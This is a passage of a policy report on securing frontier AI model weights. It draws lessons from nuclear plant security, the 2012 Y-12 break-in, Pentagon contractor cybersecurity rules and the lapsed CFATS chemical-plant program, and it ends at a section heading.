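Nuclear plants use one-way links that let data flow out freely but keep commands from getting in. This design is suited to preventing sabotage, but to prevent theft, an AI developer has to restrict what goes out. A training cluster needs both kinds of protection, and it can't simply cut off outgoing traffic if researchers elsewhere are to use the model.

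The two fuel plants are a closer match, since they must prevent theft. They weigh and record their uranium, so a missing quantity should eventually show up in the accounts. This check wouldn't work for model weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original file intact. The nearest substitute would be a tamper-resistant record of every system that reads the weights and all outgoing data. Developers would have to examine this record continuously, because a yearly audit would come long after the copy had left.

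Guards would still protect a cluster against saboteurs, and against intruders who try to attach a device or carry off equipment. Frontier developers could afford a guard force as large as a nuclear plant's. But it would not stop someone on another continent from stealing over a network. A regulator who began with armed guards and fences would therefore be starting with the part of the nuclear model that is easiest to copy but least useful against remote theft.

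Mock attacks could work better for AI than for reactors. A government team could try to steal a decoy file, stored and protected exactly as real weights are. The team could use real hacking tools, so it would need fewer of the pauses and simulations that make mock gunfights hard to judge. It could also attack without warning, since nobody would be at risk of being shot by mistake. The strictest regime that Mitch and colleagues sketch includes independent government penetration testing (authorized attempts to break in). But a clumsy test could interrupt an expensive training run, and a team that succeeded would know how to steal the real weights.

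The NRC can require its tests because nobody may run a reactor without its license. A regulator of training clusters would need comparable power from Congress, and the law would have to specify who does the testing. Under the 2005 statute, the NRC "shall conduct" evaluations that include mock attacks and must limit conflicts of interest, but the agency evidently believes it can comply by observing a company's own exercise.

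## The 2012 break-in at the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex

The NRC regulates private reactors but has no authority over the plants that make parts for American nuclear weapons. Those plants belong to the Energy Department (DOE), which writes its own security rules and oversees its own contractors. One of them, the Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, also stores highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a nuclear bomb. In July 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through its fences at night. They were hammering on the wall of the uranium building when a guard drove up.

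Government ownership or heavy spending on guards and alarms would not guarantee that a training cluster was safe. Y-12 was broken into in 2012 even though the government owned it and its security budget for that year was about $150 million. That is around nine times what a large commercial reactor probably spends on security each year, although Y-12 has far more dangerous material to protect.

### How the Energy Department oversees itself

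Within the department, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is responsible for Y-12 and six other weapons sites. Congress created the agency in 1999 after security failures at the weapons laboratories. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2014), the department issues directives on guards, alarms and other security matters, including a classified description of the attackers a site must withstand. These directives become terms of the contracts with the private companies that run and guard the sites.

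In 2012 three groups checked whether a site met the rules. The contractor inspected itself, and NNSA's local office oversaw the contractor. A separate DOE office inspected the sites and ran mock attacks, but it could not make anyone fix the problems it found. Deputy Secretary Daniel Poneman defended this limit in written answers in the House Armed Services Committee's *Y-12 Intrusion* (2013), arguing that a site's managers should be accountable for fixing its problems. But those managers were also responsible for the weapons work and its budget, and everyone involved ultimately answered to the Secretary of Energy.

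Between 2009 and 2012 the department loosened these checks. NNSA's physical security budget had doubled, from about $360 million in 2001 to $728 million in 2008, and critics inside and outside the government complained that the rules were burdensome. The independent office suspended its comprehensive inspections from 2010 until April 2012. NNSA's local offices relied more on the contractors' own inspections, and new NNSA policies gave contractors more freedom to accept security risks. Officials called this approach "eyes on, hands off."

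### The night of July 28

Megan Rice, the nun, came with two Army veterans, Michael Walli and Greg Boertje-Obed. They cut through four layers of fences, according to the Sixth Circuit's ruling on their appeal, *USA v. Megan Rice* (2015). Three of the fences surrounded the uranium building. Walli said the group spent at least two hours on the site, and an NNSA official declined to comment on how long they were there, Oak Ridge Today (2012) reported.

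The fullest public account of the guards' response is the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012). The activists set off several alarms, which the guards knew about immediately, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. A guard posted inside the building, beside the activists' point of entry, checked the area with a swiveling zoom camera. The rules forbade this unless the camera was locked in place, because an intruder can watch a moving camera and dodge it. The camera picked up the activists as they breached the barriers, but the guard didn't notice them on the screen. Another guard silenced an alarm without looking outside.

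The activists hung banners, painted slogans, splashed blood and struck the building with small hammers. Guards heard the hammering and assumed it was a maintenance crew. They told investigators that crews often arrived in the dark without notice.

Kirk Garland, the first guard to respond, arrived at around 4:30 a.m., according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He stayed in his vehicle for a while to take a call from a supervisor, and said he didn't see the activists until they walked up and surrendered. They offered him bread and read him a statement. He didn't draw his weapon or stop them from wandering and taking things out of their backpacks. Nobody secured the scene until a supervisor arrived.

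The damage came to about $8,000. The government shut the plant for 15 days while it investigated.

### False alarms and broken cameras

The guards responded badly, but they were also used to disregarding alarms. Representative Loretta Sanchez told the House Armed Services Committee that Y-12 had hundreds of false alarms a day. Even 200 a day would mean one about every seven minutes.

A security upgrade made this worse. Y-12 was installing a more sensitive alarm system called Argus, but NNSA's budget for the project didn't cover new sensors and wiring. When workers connected Argus to the old sensors, false and nuisance alarms rose by nearly 25 percent, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015).

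Guards can check a doubtful alarm on camera, but one fixed camera covering the place where the activists got in had been out of service for about six months. Another security feature, which the investigators did not describe publicly, would probably have detected the activists as soon as they entered the fenced zone, but it was also broken. Nobody knew how long it had been broken, because routine tests checked only that it was sending a feed.

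DOE required sites to start repairing critical security equipment within 24 hours. Y-12 had put its cameras in a lower category, so their repairs could wait, whereas Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas, classed its cameras as critical. NNSA's own policy set no deadline for repairs. The repair backlog also grew because maintenance workers had to install the new alarm system as well as maintain the old equipment.

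While equipment was broken, the contractor relied on "compensatory measures", such as sending a guard to check each alarm. These are reasonable for a few days, but Neile Miller, NNSA's second-ranking official, told Congress that they were often cheaper for the contractor than repairs, so it had little reason to hurry. Managers received a daily list of all the degraded equipment but never assessed the combined effect of the outages in any one area.

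Staff at a training cluster could easily develop the same habits. Software that detects data theft also produces false alarms, and staff who investigate hundreds of them will be tempted to stop looking closely. If a rule only required developers to have such software, a developer could comply even if its staff ignored the alarms. An inspector would learn more from the false alarm rate, the age of the oldest unrepaired fault, and a surprise test of whether anyone responds.

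### Two contractors for one job

Babcock & Wilcox (B&W) ran the plant and maintained its alarms and cameras, while WSI Oak Ridge supplied the guards under a separate contract with NNSA. The guards therefore depended on equipment that another company had to fix, and they often learned that a device was broken only when they tried to use it.

The split also hampered the upgrade. By October 2011 the list of problems with Argus had grown to almost 200, including 36 that were critical to how the system worked. The project manager put them off until after the system was running, and security officials came under pressure not to raise them at daily project meetings. The project still finished on schedule and within budget, and it met all its formal requirements.

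A developer that rents its training cluster would similarly split responsibility with its landlord, so their contract would have to specify who repairs what, and how quickly.

### Excellent on paper

Before the break-in, senior NNSA officials considered Y-12 one of their better sites. For fiscal year 2011, NNSA rated B&W's security work "excellent," which helped the company earn $51 million in incentive fees. According to Sanchez, B&W had written the first draft of its own evaluation. The site's quarterly reports to NNSA headquarters also drew on the contractors' self-assessments. NNSA had certified B&W's system for monitoring its own performance, but GAO found that the system left out key measures of false alarms and equipment maintenance.

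Sanchez cited a Washington Post report that DOE's independent inspectors had found broken cameras, sloppy maintenance and poorly trained guards two years before the break-in. In March 2012, NNSA's local staff watched the contractor test motion sensors at one facility and concluded that its methods were inadequate and broke the rules, but other NNSA officials at Y-12 decided that this was not a security vulnerability. In May, a DOE assessment found that the site's systems had a high probability of detecting intruders. The alarms did go off in July, but the assessment had covered only the alarm system, not the guards' response.

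Federal officials who knew about the repair backlog told the DOE Office of Inspector General that they "could no longer intervene" as long as the contractor had compensatory measures in place. NNSA's leaders later said people had misunderstood the policy. Brigadier General Sandra Finan, who led a review for NNSA after the break-in, testified in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *DOE Management and Oversight of Its Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013) that the system demanded a lot of paperwork, but officials had lost the ability to see how well security worked. She said lower-level staff knew about serious problems, and middle managers kept the information from reaching the top.

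### Consequences for the companies, officials and activists

The six top managers at the two contractors retired or lost their posts. *Kohlhorst, Klemm retire from Y-12; new manager starts* (Huotari, 2012) reported that two B&W executives had retired within two weeks.

Five guards lost their jobs, rank or pay. Garland received his dismissal letter on August 10. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued in *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle* that Garland, who had worked at nuclear weapons sites for 30 years, was taking the blame for wider failures. NNSA reassigned its security chief and the senior federal security official at Y-12. Michael Turner, who chaired the Armed Services hearing, complained that reassignment and retirement did not amount to accountability.

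NNSA soon put the guards under B&W's contract, so that one company was responsible for all security. By March 2013, NNSA had ended WSI's role and chosen a new company to run the plant. During the inspection that followed the break-in, an inspector had also found a copy of the guards' written test in a WSI patrol vehicle, a day before they were due to take it. Many WSI employees had received the test with answers. Investigators found no evidence of an attempt to cheat but doubted the contractors' testimony, according to Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012).

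Prosecutors first charged the activists with trespassing and damaging government property. When the three refused to plead guilty, prosecutors replaced the trespassing charge with sabotage, which carries up to 20 years in prison. A jury convicted them, and the judge sentenced Rice to 35 months and each of the men to 62 months.

In May 2015 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the sabotage convictions by two votes to one. It held that sabotage requires an intent to impair the country's capacity to wage war or defend itself, and that the activists had meant only to protest. General claims about Y-12's importance to national defense were not enough to prove otherwise. The court upheld the property convictions and ordered resentencing for all three activists.

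### What later reviews found

Y-12 quickly fixed the cameras and added barriers around the uranium building, although one camera failed again within days. NNSA canceled planned cuts to the guard force and began restoring the DOE directives it had replaced.

Changing the management took longer. NNSA headquarters began its own regular security inspections in 2013, then dropped them under a new acting leader. It also reorganized its security office twice. In 2014 GAO reported that some officials described the period since the break-in as "chaotic" or "dysfunctional," and that NNSA still lacked the long-term security plan its task force had recommended.

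In a 2015 follow-up, the DOE Office of Inspector General found that false and nuisance alarms had averaged more than 35 percent of the alarms operators handled each month from May 2012 to July 2014. Y-12 had spent over $50 million on its upgrade, and a review by the site estimated that finishing it would cost about $300 million. NNSA said the real cost was unknown.

At the 2013 hearing, Representative Diana DeGette described a cycle in which an incident brings a vigorous response, time passes quietly, contractors complain about paperwork, and officials relax the rules until something else goes wrong. Finan's evidence supports this account. Earlier reviews had reached much the same findings, but officials had made changes mainly to close each finding, so the changes didn't last. The NRC's 2026 decision to cut inspections, after years in which few plants failed, carries a similar risk.

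### Whether ownership or money helped

As the owner, the government could have insisted on repairs at any time, but it didn't. Ownership also gave it a reason to lower the security standard, because it both decided which attackers Y-12 had to withstand and paid for the defenses. In December 2011, NNSA's security chief told the site to stop working toward full compliance with DOE's 2008 threat policy, in anticipation of a less demanding one. An outside regulator would not have had to pay for the defenses, but it might still have missed the problems, as the NRC missed the sleeping guards at Peach Bottom. Military control doesn't guarantee security either. Turner compared Y-12's failure to the Air Force's unauthorized shipment of nuclear weapons to a Louisiana base in 2007.

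The break-in is less clear-cut evidence against relying on security spending. Contractor officials blamed tight budgets, and they had a point about the missing sensors. NNSA had also dropped a barrier from the plans for the uranium building. Some officials attributed this to cost and others to the building's strength. But several of that night's failures would have cost little to prevent. The site needed to repair a camera, tell guards at the start of a shift what was broken, and have someone look outside when an alarm rang. A regulator who knew only a developer's total security spending would have little idea whether the developer did such things.

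The break-in doesn't show that thieves could have taken uranium from Y-12. The activists stole nothing and stayed outside a building that Sanchez called extremely robust, and guards might have reacted faster to an armed attack. It also doesn't show that security was as weak at every DOE site. A DOE review found that the problems were concentrated at Y-12 and that security was adequate at the other sites with the most dangerous material.

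The activists were easier to catch than a thief would be, though, because they wanted attention. They made noise, stayed beside the building and surrendered to the first guard they met. Someone who broke into a training cluster to attach a hidden device would try to leave before guards arrived.

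## Security rules for defense contractors that hold secrets

Defense contractors, much like AI developers, are private companies with files that foreign governments want to copy. About 200,000 contractors supply the US Defense Department, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Two sets of rules govern how they protect the department's information. Companies that do classified work belong to the National Industrial Security Program, in which the government vets the company and its staff, approves its computers and inspects its offices. Companies with sensitive but unclassified data must follow a security clause in their contracts, and for years the department mostly took their word that they did.

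### Classified work

President George H. W. Bush created the National Industrial Security Program in 1993. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs it for the Pentagon and dozens of other agencies, and it covers roughly 12,500 sites.

- The company needs a facility clearance. It can't simply apply for one, because a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it for classified work. DCSA looks at who owns the company and whether a foreign investor could influence it, and the top executives need clearances of their own.
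- Every employee who will see classified information needs a personnel clearance and a work reason to see that particular information. Investigators go through the person's finances, foreign contacts, criminal record and drug use, and automated checks continue afterwards.
- DCSA must authorize each of the company's computer systems before it handles classified data.
- DCSA's inspectors visit and rate the company on a five-step scale from superior to unsatisfactory. A company that does badly enough can lose its facility clearance, and its classified contracts with it.

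A frontier developer could apply most of these rules to the small group of people able to copy a full set of model weights. Applying them to a whole training cluster would be harder, because changes that affect a classified system's security need new approval, and engineers change a cluster's software all the time.

### The clause for everything else

A lot of valuable military data isn't classified. Drawings of aircraft parts and test results often count as controlled unclassified information (CUI), which the government must keep from the public but handles under looser rules than classified data. The contract clause DFARS 252.204-7012 requires companies holding CUI to take 110 security measures from a NIST standard, such as multifactor login and encryption of portable drives. They must also report cyber incidents within 72 hours (Secureframe, 2026) and pass the same duties on to subcontractors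 who receive the data.

Companies had until the end of 2017 to comply. But before awarding a contract, the Pentagon had no routine way to check whether a company had taken any of the 110 measures.

The Secretary of Defense requested the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019). The auditors selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth $1 million or more. They excluded 17 because the contract had expired, the company held no controlled unclassified information, or the data was on government systems. At the remaining nine, they found failings including missing multifactor login, weak passwords, unfixed vulnerabilities and poor control of portable drives. They also revisited a tenth company from an earlier audit.

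The nine companies weren't chosen at random, so they can't represent all 12,075. Still, a second audit in 2022 found violations at all ten research contractors it examined, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. Some of the worst findings in 2019 were about the government. Contracting offices didn't always know which contracts involved CUI, so the Pentagon didn't know how much of its information contractors held. In one case, classified information ended up on a commercial cloud service and a webmail server. Neither the contractor nor the responsible defense agency acted promptly, and the information stayed there for almost two years.

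### Outside assessors, and then a pause

The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Its first two levels check whether companies have taken the security measures already required of them, and add no new ones.

| Level | Information held | Measures | Planned check | Pentagon estimate of the cost of assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine contract information | 15 | Self-assessment every year | $4,000 to $6,000 |
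| 2 | CUI | 110 | Every three years, by an outside assessor if the data is defense-related, otherwise by the company | $105,000 to $118,000 with an outside assessor, $37,000 to $49,000 without |
| 3 | Critical CUI | 134 | Government assessors every three years | $10,000 to $41,000, on top of level 2 |

These figures leave out the cost of the security itself, which the Pentagon estimated only for the 24 extra measures at level 3. It expected a small company to spend $2.7 million on them at the start and $490,000 a year after that, and a larger company to spend $21.1 million and then $4.1 million a year. Level 3 is meant to stop state hackers, so a frontier developer would probably have to spend at least as much as the larger company, which it could easily afford.

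The first phase began on November 10, 2025, and required only self-assessments. Outside assessments were to start a year later, in the second phase. On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the second phase, citing the burden on small companies and a shortage of assessors (Lopez, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, 2026). It told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside or government certification from solicitations and existing contracts (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II*, 2026). The Pentagon's chief information officer (DoD CIO) describes the program as paused in its first phase, with self-assessments and a few government checks. Seven years after the audit, the department again relies mainly on companies to assess themselves.

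Assessors were in short supply. According to GAO, there were 92 authorized assessment firms and 633 certified assessors at the end of 2025. Elevate Consult's *CMMC Town Hall Reveals Critical Level 2 Updates for Defense Contractors* gives 896 final level 2 certificates in February 2026, and PJR's *CMMC April 2026 Town Hall Update* gives about 1,100 certificates and 103 firms two months later. According to a vendor's press release on Business Wire, 118,000 companies need level 2 certification. By that figure, fewer than 1 percent had it. To assess all of them every three years, each of the 633 assessors would have to complete about 62 assessments a year if they worked alone. They normally work in teams, so each would have to take part in more.

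The Pentagon had planned to issue waivers if there were too few assessors. GAO warned in March that frequent waivers could defeat the program's purpose of verifying what companies were doing.

Kirsten Davies, who holds that post, says the program was also measuring the wrong thing. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she said in September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). She wants something more continuous than a check every three years. Her criticism of the three-year certificate is fair, but it applies more strongly to the three-year self-assessment, which the pause leaves in place. Both audits found failings at companies that had vouched for their own compliance. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and so has a stake in the outcome, argues that the program isn't bureaucratic because private firms do the assessments, but it supports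 cutting unnecessary costs and duplicate paperwork.

More than half of those who answered the Pentagon's request for comments supported the pause, Davies said. In late October a task force outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). These were only options, including a narrower restart of outside assessment, and the Pentagon had set no new deadline, according to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*. Most respondents to a survey reported in MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* already had level 2 certification or were still working toward it during the pause, although Redspin, the company behind the survey, sells CMMC assessments.

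### How heavy is the burden on small companies?

The Small Business Administration put the total cost of compliance for a small firm at up to about $593,800 per certification (SBA (2026)), nearly six times the Pentagon's estimate of about $102,000 for a small company's first outside assessment at level 2. According to CSIS, most of the gap exists because the Pentagon counted only the assessment, including about $31,000 for the assessor, and assumed that companies had already taken the 110 measures. Many hadn't, so they also had to pay for new systems and staff.

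So the outside check is a small part of the expense. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reminds contractors that the 110 measures and the self-assessments are still enforceable while the check is paused. A company can save far more by falsely claiming to have taken the measures than by skipping the outside check.

Some of the complaints are still valid. Large contractors have been demanding level 2 compliance from subcontractors that don't hold any CUI, in case they need to share some later. A company seeking its first defense contract may have to pay the full cost of compliance before it has won any work. Officials also label documents so inconsistently that companies can't tell what they have to protect. Even so, a drawing stolen from a small machine shop is as useful to the thief as the same drawing stolen from a large contractor.

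Few of these problems would arise in regulating frontier developers, since a small government team could assess each of them every year. The team would be hard to staff, though, because checking defenses against a foreign intelligence service takes rarer skills than going through a list of 110 measures. The small-company problem would also return if the rule covered the developers' suppliers.

### Paying for a false score

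A company that lies in its self-attestation risks a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who deceives it to get paid. Employees who know about the deception can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money.

In January 2021, MORSE Corp, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 for the 110 measures, on a Pentagon scale that runs from −203 to 110. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142. It didn't correct the number until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena, and in 2025 it settled for $4.6 million. Georgia Tech Research Corporation settled a similar case for $875,000. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* points out that the government doesn't have to show that anyone broke in, because the false statement is enough.

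These cases depend on somebody inside the company coming forward, and they take years. At MORSE, the wrong score stood for more than two years, long enough for a thief to copy everything. Settlements are also uncommon. Summit 7's *We Predicted 2026. Here’s What We Got Right (and Wrong) About CMMC* (2026) counted no cybersecurity settlements with defense contractors in roughly the first half of the year. Two lawyers, Ramish and Prince, think the pause in cyber certification could increase companies' legal risk (*DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, 2026). An AI law that relied on signed statements would need similar enforcement, including the reward for insiders, but that enforcement would punish carelessness long after the weights had been stolen.

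### Two thefts

In January and February 2018, just after the deadline for the 110 measures, Chinese government hackers took 614 gigabytes of data from a company working for a Navy undersea warfare center in Rhode Island. In June, The Washington Post reported that the files included plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile to be launched from submarines. The company kept the files on its unclassified network, although officials thought such material could count as classified once combined.

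It isn't publicly known how many of the 110 measures the company had taken, so the case doesn't show whether they would have stopped the hackers. It does show that sensitive data can fall under the weaker rules when nobody classifies it. The hackers took 614 gigabytes in about two months without being stopped. At that rate, they could take the weights of a frontier model, which run to terabytes, in less than a year.

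The other case happened under the full clearance system. Harold Martin worked for at least seven contractors between 1993 and 2016 and held clearances up to top secret. For about twenty years he took home classified material, some of it from the National Security Agency. FBI agents searched his Maryland house in August 2016 and seized around 50 terabytes of data, not all of it classified. His last employer, Booz Allen Hamilton, had also employed Edward Snowden, who had copied a huge number of the agency's files three years earlier. A judge sentenced Martin to nine years in prison, though prosecutors never showed that he had passed anything on.

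Martin had passed the background checks and still carried data out of the building. Vetting reduces the number of likely thieves, but anyone who passes can still copy whatever the systems allow. For model weights, technical limits on copying, such as RAND's cap on outgoing data, are therefore at least as important as clearances.

### Clearances and foreign staff

Only American citizens can get a personnel clearance, so permanent residents are ineligible. In rare cases, the government gives a non-citizen with an urgently needed skill limited access to specified information, but never to anything top secret.

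If this rule applied to everyone at a frontier AI developer, it would exclude a large part of the research staff. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, estimated that in 2022, 38 percent of leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. Where they studied doesn't establish their citizenship, and many of those who studied in China have since become Americans. But even citizens who were eventually cleared would have to wait, since a top-secret clearance has often taken more than half a year. Researchers shut out of American laboratories could also take their know-how to foreign ones.

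The worry behind the rule is real. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centers. A foreign government can also pressure an employee through relatives at home. But citizenship is a crude way to identify such people. The test would not have stopped Martin or Snowden, who were both Americans, and it would exclude thousands of honest researchers to keep out a few spies.

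A narrower rule makes more sense. Most researchers need to run experiments on a model, but few need to copy its weights. A developer could let most researchers work through a controlled interface and reserve the strictest vetting for administrators who can access the weight files. The contract clause for unclassified data already works without a general citizenship test, although export-control law limits some of that data to citizens, permanent residents and refugees. Developers would also need a legal basis for a stricter policy. American law generally forbids employers to reject refugees and many permanent residents for not being citizens, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship.

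Ownership would raise a similar problem, because several frontier developers have taken money from state investment funds in the Persian Gulf. To get a facility clearance, they would have to convince DCSA that those investors couldn't influence classified work.

### A duty that a company can decline

All of these rules apply to a company through its contracts. A company that doesn't want the duties can turn down the work, and according to MeriTalk, Davies said small companies and new entrants were already opting out because of CMMC. A shipbuilder would have to close if it left the defense market, but a frontier developer would only be inconvenienced. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is little compared with what these companies earn from other customers or spend on data centers.

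Even a developer that takes the money would have to protect the Pentagon's documents under these rules but not its own model weights, which are far more valuable. The official definition of CUI excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems and that neither came from the government nor was created for it. That exclusion covers a model trained for the commercial market. Classification has a similar limit, since the government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls.

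The government could refuse in its contracts to buy from any developer that didn't secure its weights, and researchers at RAND have proposed an authorization for federal use along those lines. But the Pentagon would probably find that refusal hard to enforce, because it has only a few frontier developers to choose from. In the CMMC pause, it gave up its outside checks for fear of losing suppliers, even though it could choose from thousands of machine shops.

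## The chemical plant security program that lapsed in 2023

From 2007 to 2023, the federal Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) required almost any company with enough of certain dangerous chemicals to report them, and required the riskiest sites to meet binding security standards. A defense contractor can avoid the Pentagon's security rules by turning down the work, but the CFATS duties didn't depend on a government contract. They ended when the program's statute expired in July 2023. The chemical industry is still on the federal list of critical sectors, but the listing alone doesn't require plants to take any security measures.

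### One plant, from first report to inspection

Suppose a distributor began storing chlorine in a warehouse outside a city in 2018. Chlorine was one of more than 300 "chemicals of interest," each with a threshold quantity and concentration. The government worried that attackers might release these chemicals on site, steal them to make weapons, or sabotage them, for example by mixing them with water. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) describes what happened next.

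Once its stock passed the threshold, the distributor had 60 days to report what chemicals it held, how much, and how it stored them, using an online survey called the Top-Screen. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which later ran the program through CISA, then estimated the site's risk from the threat of an attack, the site's vulnerability and the likely consequences. DHS found that most sites were not high-risk, and these had no further security duties. It placed the rest in four tiers, with the riskiest in Tier 1.

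If the warehouse was placed in Tier 3, the distributor had 120 days to submit an assessment of its weaknesses and a site security plan. The plan had to satisfy 18 outcome-based standards covering subjects such as the perimeter, access, background checks and cybersecurity. The company could fence the whole property or lock the chlorine in a cage inside the building, as long as the result was good enough for its tier. From 2014, companies in the two lower tiers could also adopt a list of measures that the department considered sufficient, and skip the first inspection.

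Otherwise, analysts read the plan, and inspectors visited to compare it with the site and count the chemicals. When the department approved the plan, the company's own promises became binding. Inspectors returned 12 to 18 months later to see whether the company had kept them, and then every year or two. A company that didn't fix a violation risked a fine or, in limited circumstances, an order to shut down.

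The distributor also had to have anyone with unescorted access to the chlorine checked against the government's terrorist watchlist. This requirement applied to the highest-risk plants from December 2015 and to the others from July 2019. Companies couldn't do the check themselves because they don't have access to the list.

### Ten years to get running

The program took about a decade to start working as designed. In April 2013, six years after DHS issued the rules, about 3,120 security plans were waiting for review. The department expected to approve 30 to 40 a month, and GAO calculated that clearing the backlog would take another seven to nine years. Reviewers sped up, partly by having experts read different parts of a plan at the same time. The Washington Times (2015) reported that about 900 plans were left by April 2015 and would take another 9 to 12 months to review.

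Even then, inspectors had checked few companies to see whether they were carrying out their plans. Inspectors had completed 83 compliance inspections, and nearly half of the plants inspected had not done everything they had promised, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2015), a specialist blog. Regular repeat inspections began only in March 2017.

The program had caught up by June 2023, its last full month, when 3,070 of the 3,242 plants it covered had approved plans. Inspectors had carried out 10,785 compliance inspections by then, including 169 that month, according to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Monthly Statistics*.

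Outcome-based standards caused some of the delay. They let each company propose its own solution, so reviewers had to assess every plan individually rather than check it against a list of required measures.

The department also relied on companies to describe their own hazards. One site with more than 200,000 pounds of ammonia reported that a release could endanger people up to 0.9 miles away. GAO's investigators estimated the distance at 2.4 miles or more. A mistake like that could put a plant in too low a tier or leave it out of the program.

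### How much safer the plants became

Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said the program had improved security at high-risk plants by 60 percent, MeriTalk reported. The figure is the agency's own, and outsiders have had no good way to check it. In 2018 GAO found that the department's performance measure didn't capture how much less vulnerable a plant became after carrying out its plan. GAO recommended tracking this, and the recommendation was still open in April 2020. When GAO later asked for the program's old data, CISA no longer kept it in a form reliable enough to use.

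The evidence that companies reduced the hazard itself is firmer. Spaulding (2012), a senior DHS official, told Congress that more than 1,800 sites had removed all their listed chemicals since the program began, and that another 900 or more had cut their stocks enough to stop being high-risk. Together, these sites nearly equaled the number of plants the program covered when it lapsed. Some of the companies probably had other reasons, and some of the chemicals may have moved to other sites. But a warehouse that has switched to a weaker chemical solution is safer even if its security fails.

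### A forecast that was six times too high

In 2007 DHS predicted that CFATS would cost companies $9.84 billion over ten years, in 2017 dollars. CISA's *Retrospective Analysis of the 2007 Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2020) put the actual cost of the first ten years at $1.68 billion, 83 percent less than predicted.

| Tier | Forecast cost per plant over ten years | Later estimate |
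|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest risk) | $7.0 million | $1.39 million |
| 2 | $4.6 million | $1.20 million |
| 3 | $1.7 million | $418,000 |
| 4 | $601,000 | $422,000 |
| All four tiers | $1.66 million | $487,000 |

The average plant spent around $49,000 a year. The department had expected 5,000 high-risk plants, but there were 3,216. It had also assumed that 62 percent of them would be in the program because of a possible chemical release, which is expensive to guard against, but the share was 24 percent. Above all, it had overestimated spending on equipment and other physical security. Many plants already had fences and alarms, and the outcome-based standards let the others choose cheap solutions. The estimate for these measures fell from $6.1 billion to $112 million. More than half of the remaining cost was the time of the plants' security officers.

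The later figure is probably too low. It leaves out the government's own spending, and CISA couldn't tell whether plants had bought their existing fences for ordinary business reasons or because they expected the rules. Chemical Facility Security News searched the analysis for cybersecurity costs and found none. The $112 million is also only about $35,000 per plant over ten years, which is hard to reconcile with a 60 percent improvement unless most of the gains came from better procedures or very cheap hardware.

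The program's dollar amounts don't apply to AI developers, for whom cybersecurity would be one of the largest expenses. But an AI regulator might repeat the department's forecasting error. The department badly overestimated the cost because it didn't know what security measures companies already had. A regulator could avoid much of that error by surveying the few frontier developers before writing a rule.

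### Cyber guidance from 2009

DHS published its guide to meeting the 18 standards in May 2009. When GAO examined the program's cybersecurity work in 2020, DHS had never updated the guide and had no process for deciding when to do so. The guide predated the public discovery of Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges by taking over their industrial controls, the kind of attack a chemical plant has most reason to fear.

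Two of the five industry associations that GAO interviewed said that their larger members had moved on to newer standards, so the guide's age mattered less to those companies. Smaller companies with fewer experts were more likely to depend on the guide, which meant that the plants most in need of advice relied on the oldest advice. The cybersecurity standard itself, which called for plants to "deter cyber sabotage" and keep intruders out of critical control systems, was as sensible in 2020 as in 2009.

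Inspectors couldn't fully make up for the old guide. In July 2019, the program had 136 inspectors and two cyber analysts at headquarters. The inspectors reviewed documents, interviewed staff and toured server rooms, but they never tried to break into a plant's network, for fear of disrupting it. They could ask staff to demonstrate that a control worked, but the plant could refuse if its policies forbade this. DHS agreed with all six of GAO's recommendations, including one to review the guidance regularly.

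Leaving guidance unchanged for eleven years would be far worse in AI than in chemical security. Intelligence services had no reason to target the most capable models of 2009, and several of the attack routes on RAND's list, such as distillation, hardly mattered then. An AI law could keep its standards general, as CFATS did, but it would need to set a deadline for reviewing the guidance and fund qualified people to do it.

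### How the authority expired

Congress never made CFATS permanent. The 2006 law that created it was meant to last three years. A 2014 law extended the program for four years, one in 2019 added 15 months, and the last extension ran out in July 2023.

The program lapsed without either chamber voting to end it. The House voted 409 to 1 to continue it for two more years. On July 26 an objection in the Senate blocked a motion to take up the House bill, and the senators left for recess shortly afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky made the objection.

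On July 28, CISA announced that roughly 3,300 high-risk plants were "no longer bound" by the rules (reproduced in Chemical Facility Security News, *CFATS Expiration Notice*, 2023). Companies no longer had to report their chemicals, and inspections and watchlist checks stopped. CISA could no longer enforce the security plans it had already approved, though it encouraged companies to keep their measures in place.

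Congress had not revived the program when DHS wrote to GAO about it on August 24, 2026, and no renewal had been publicly reported by early December.

### What CISA says has been lost

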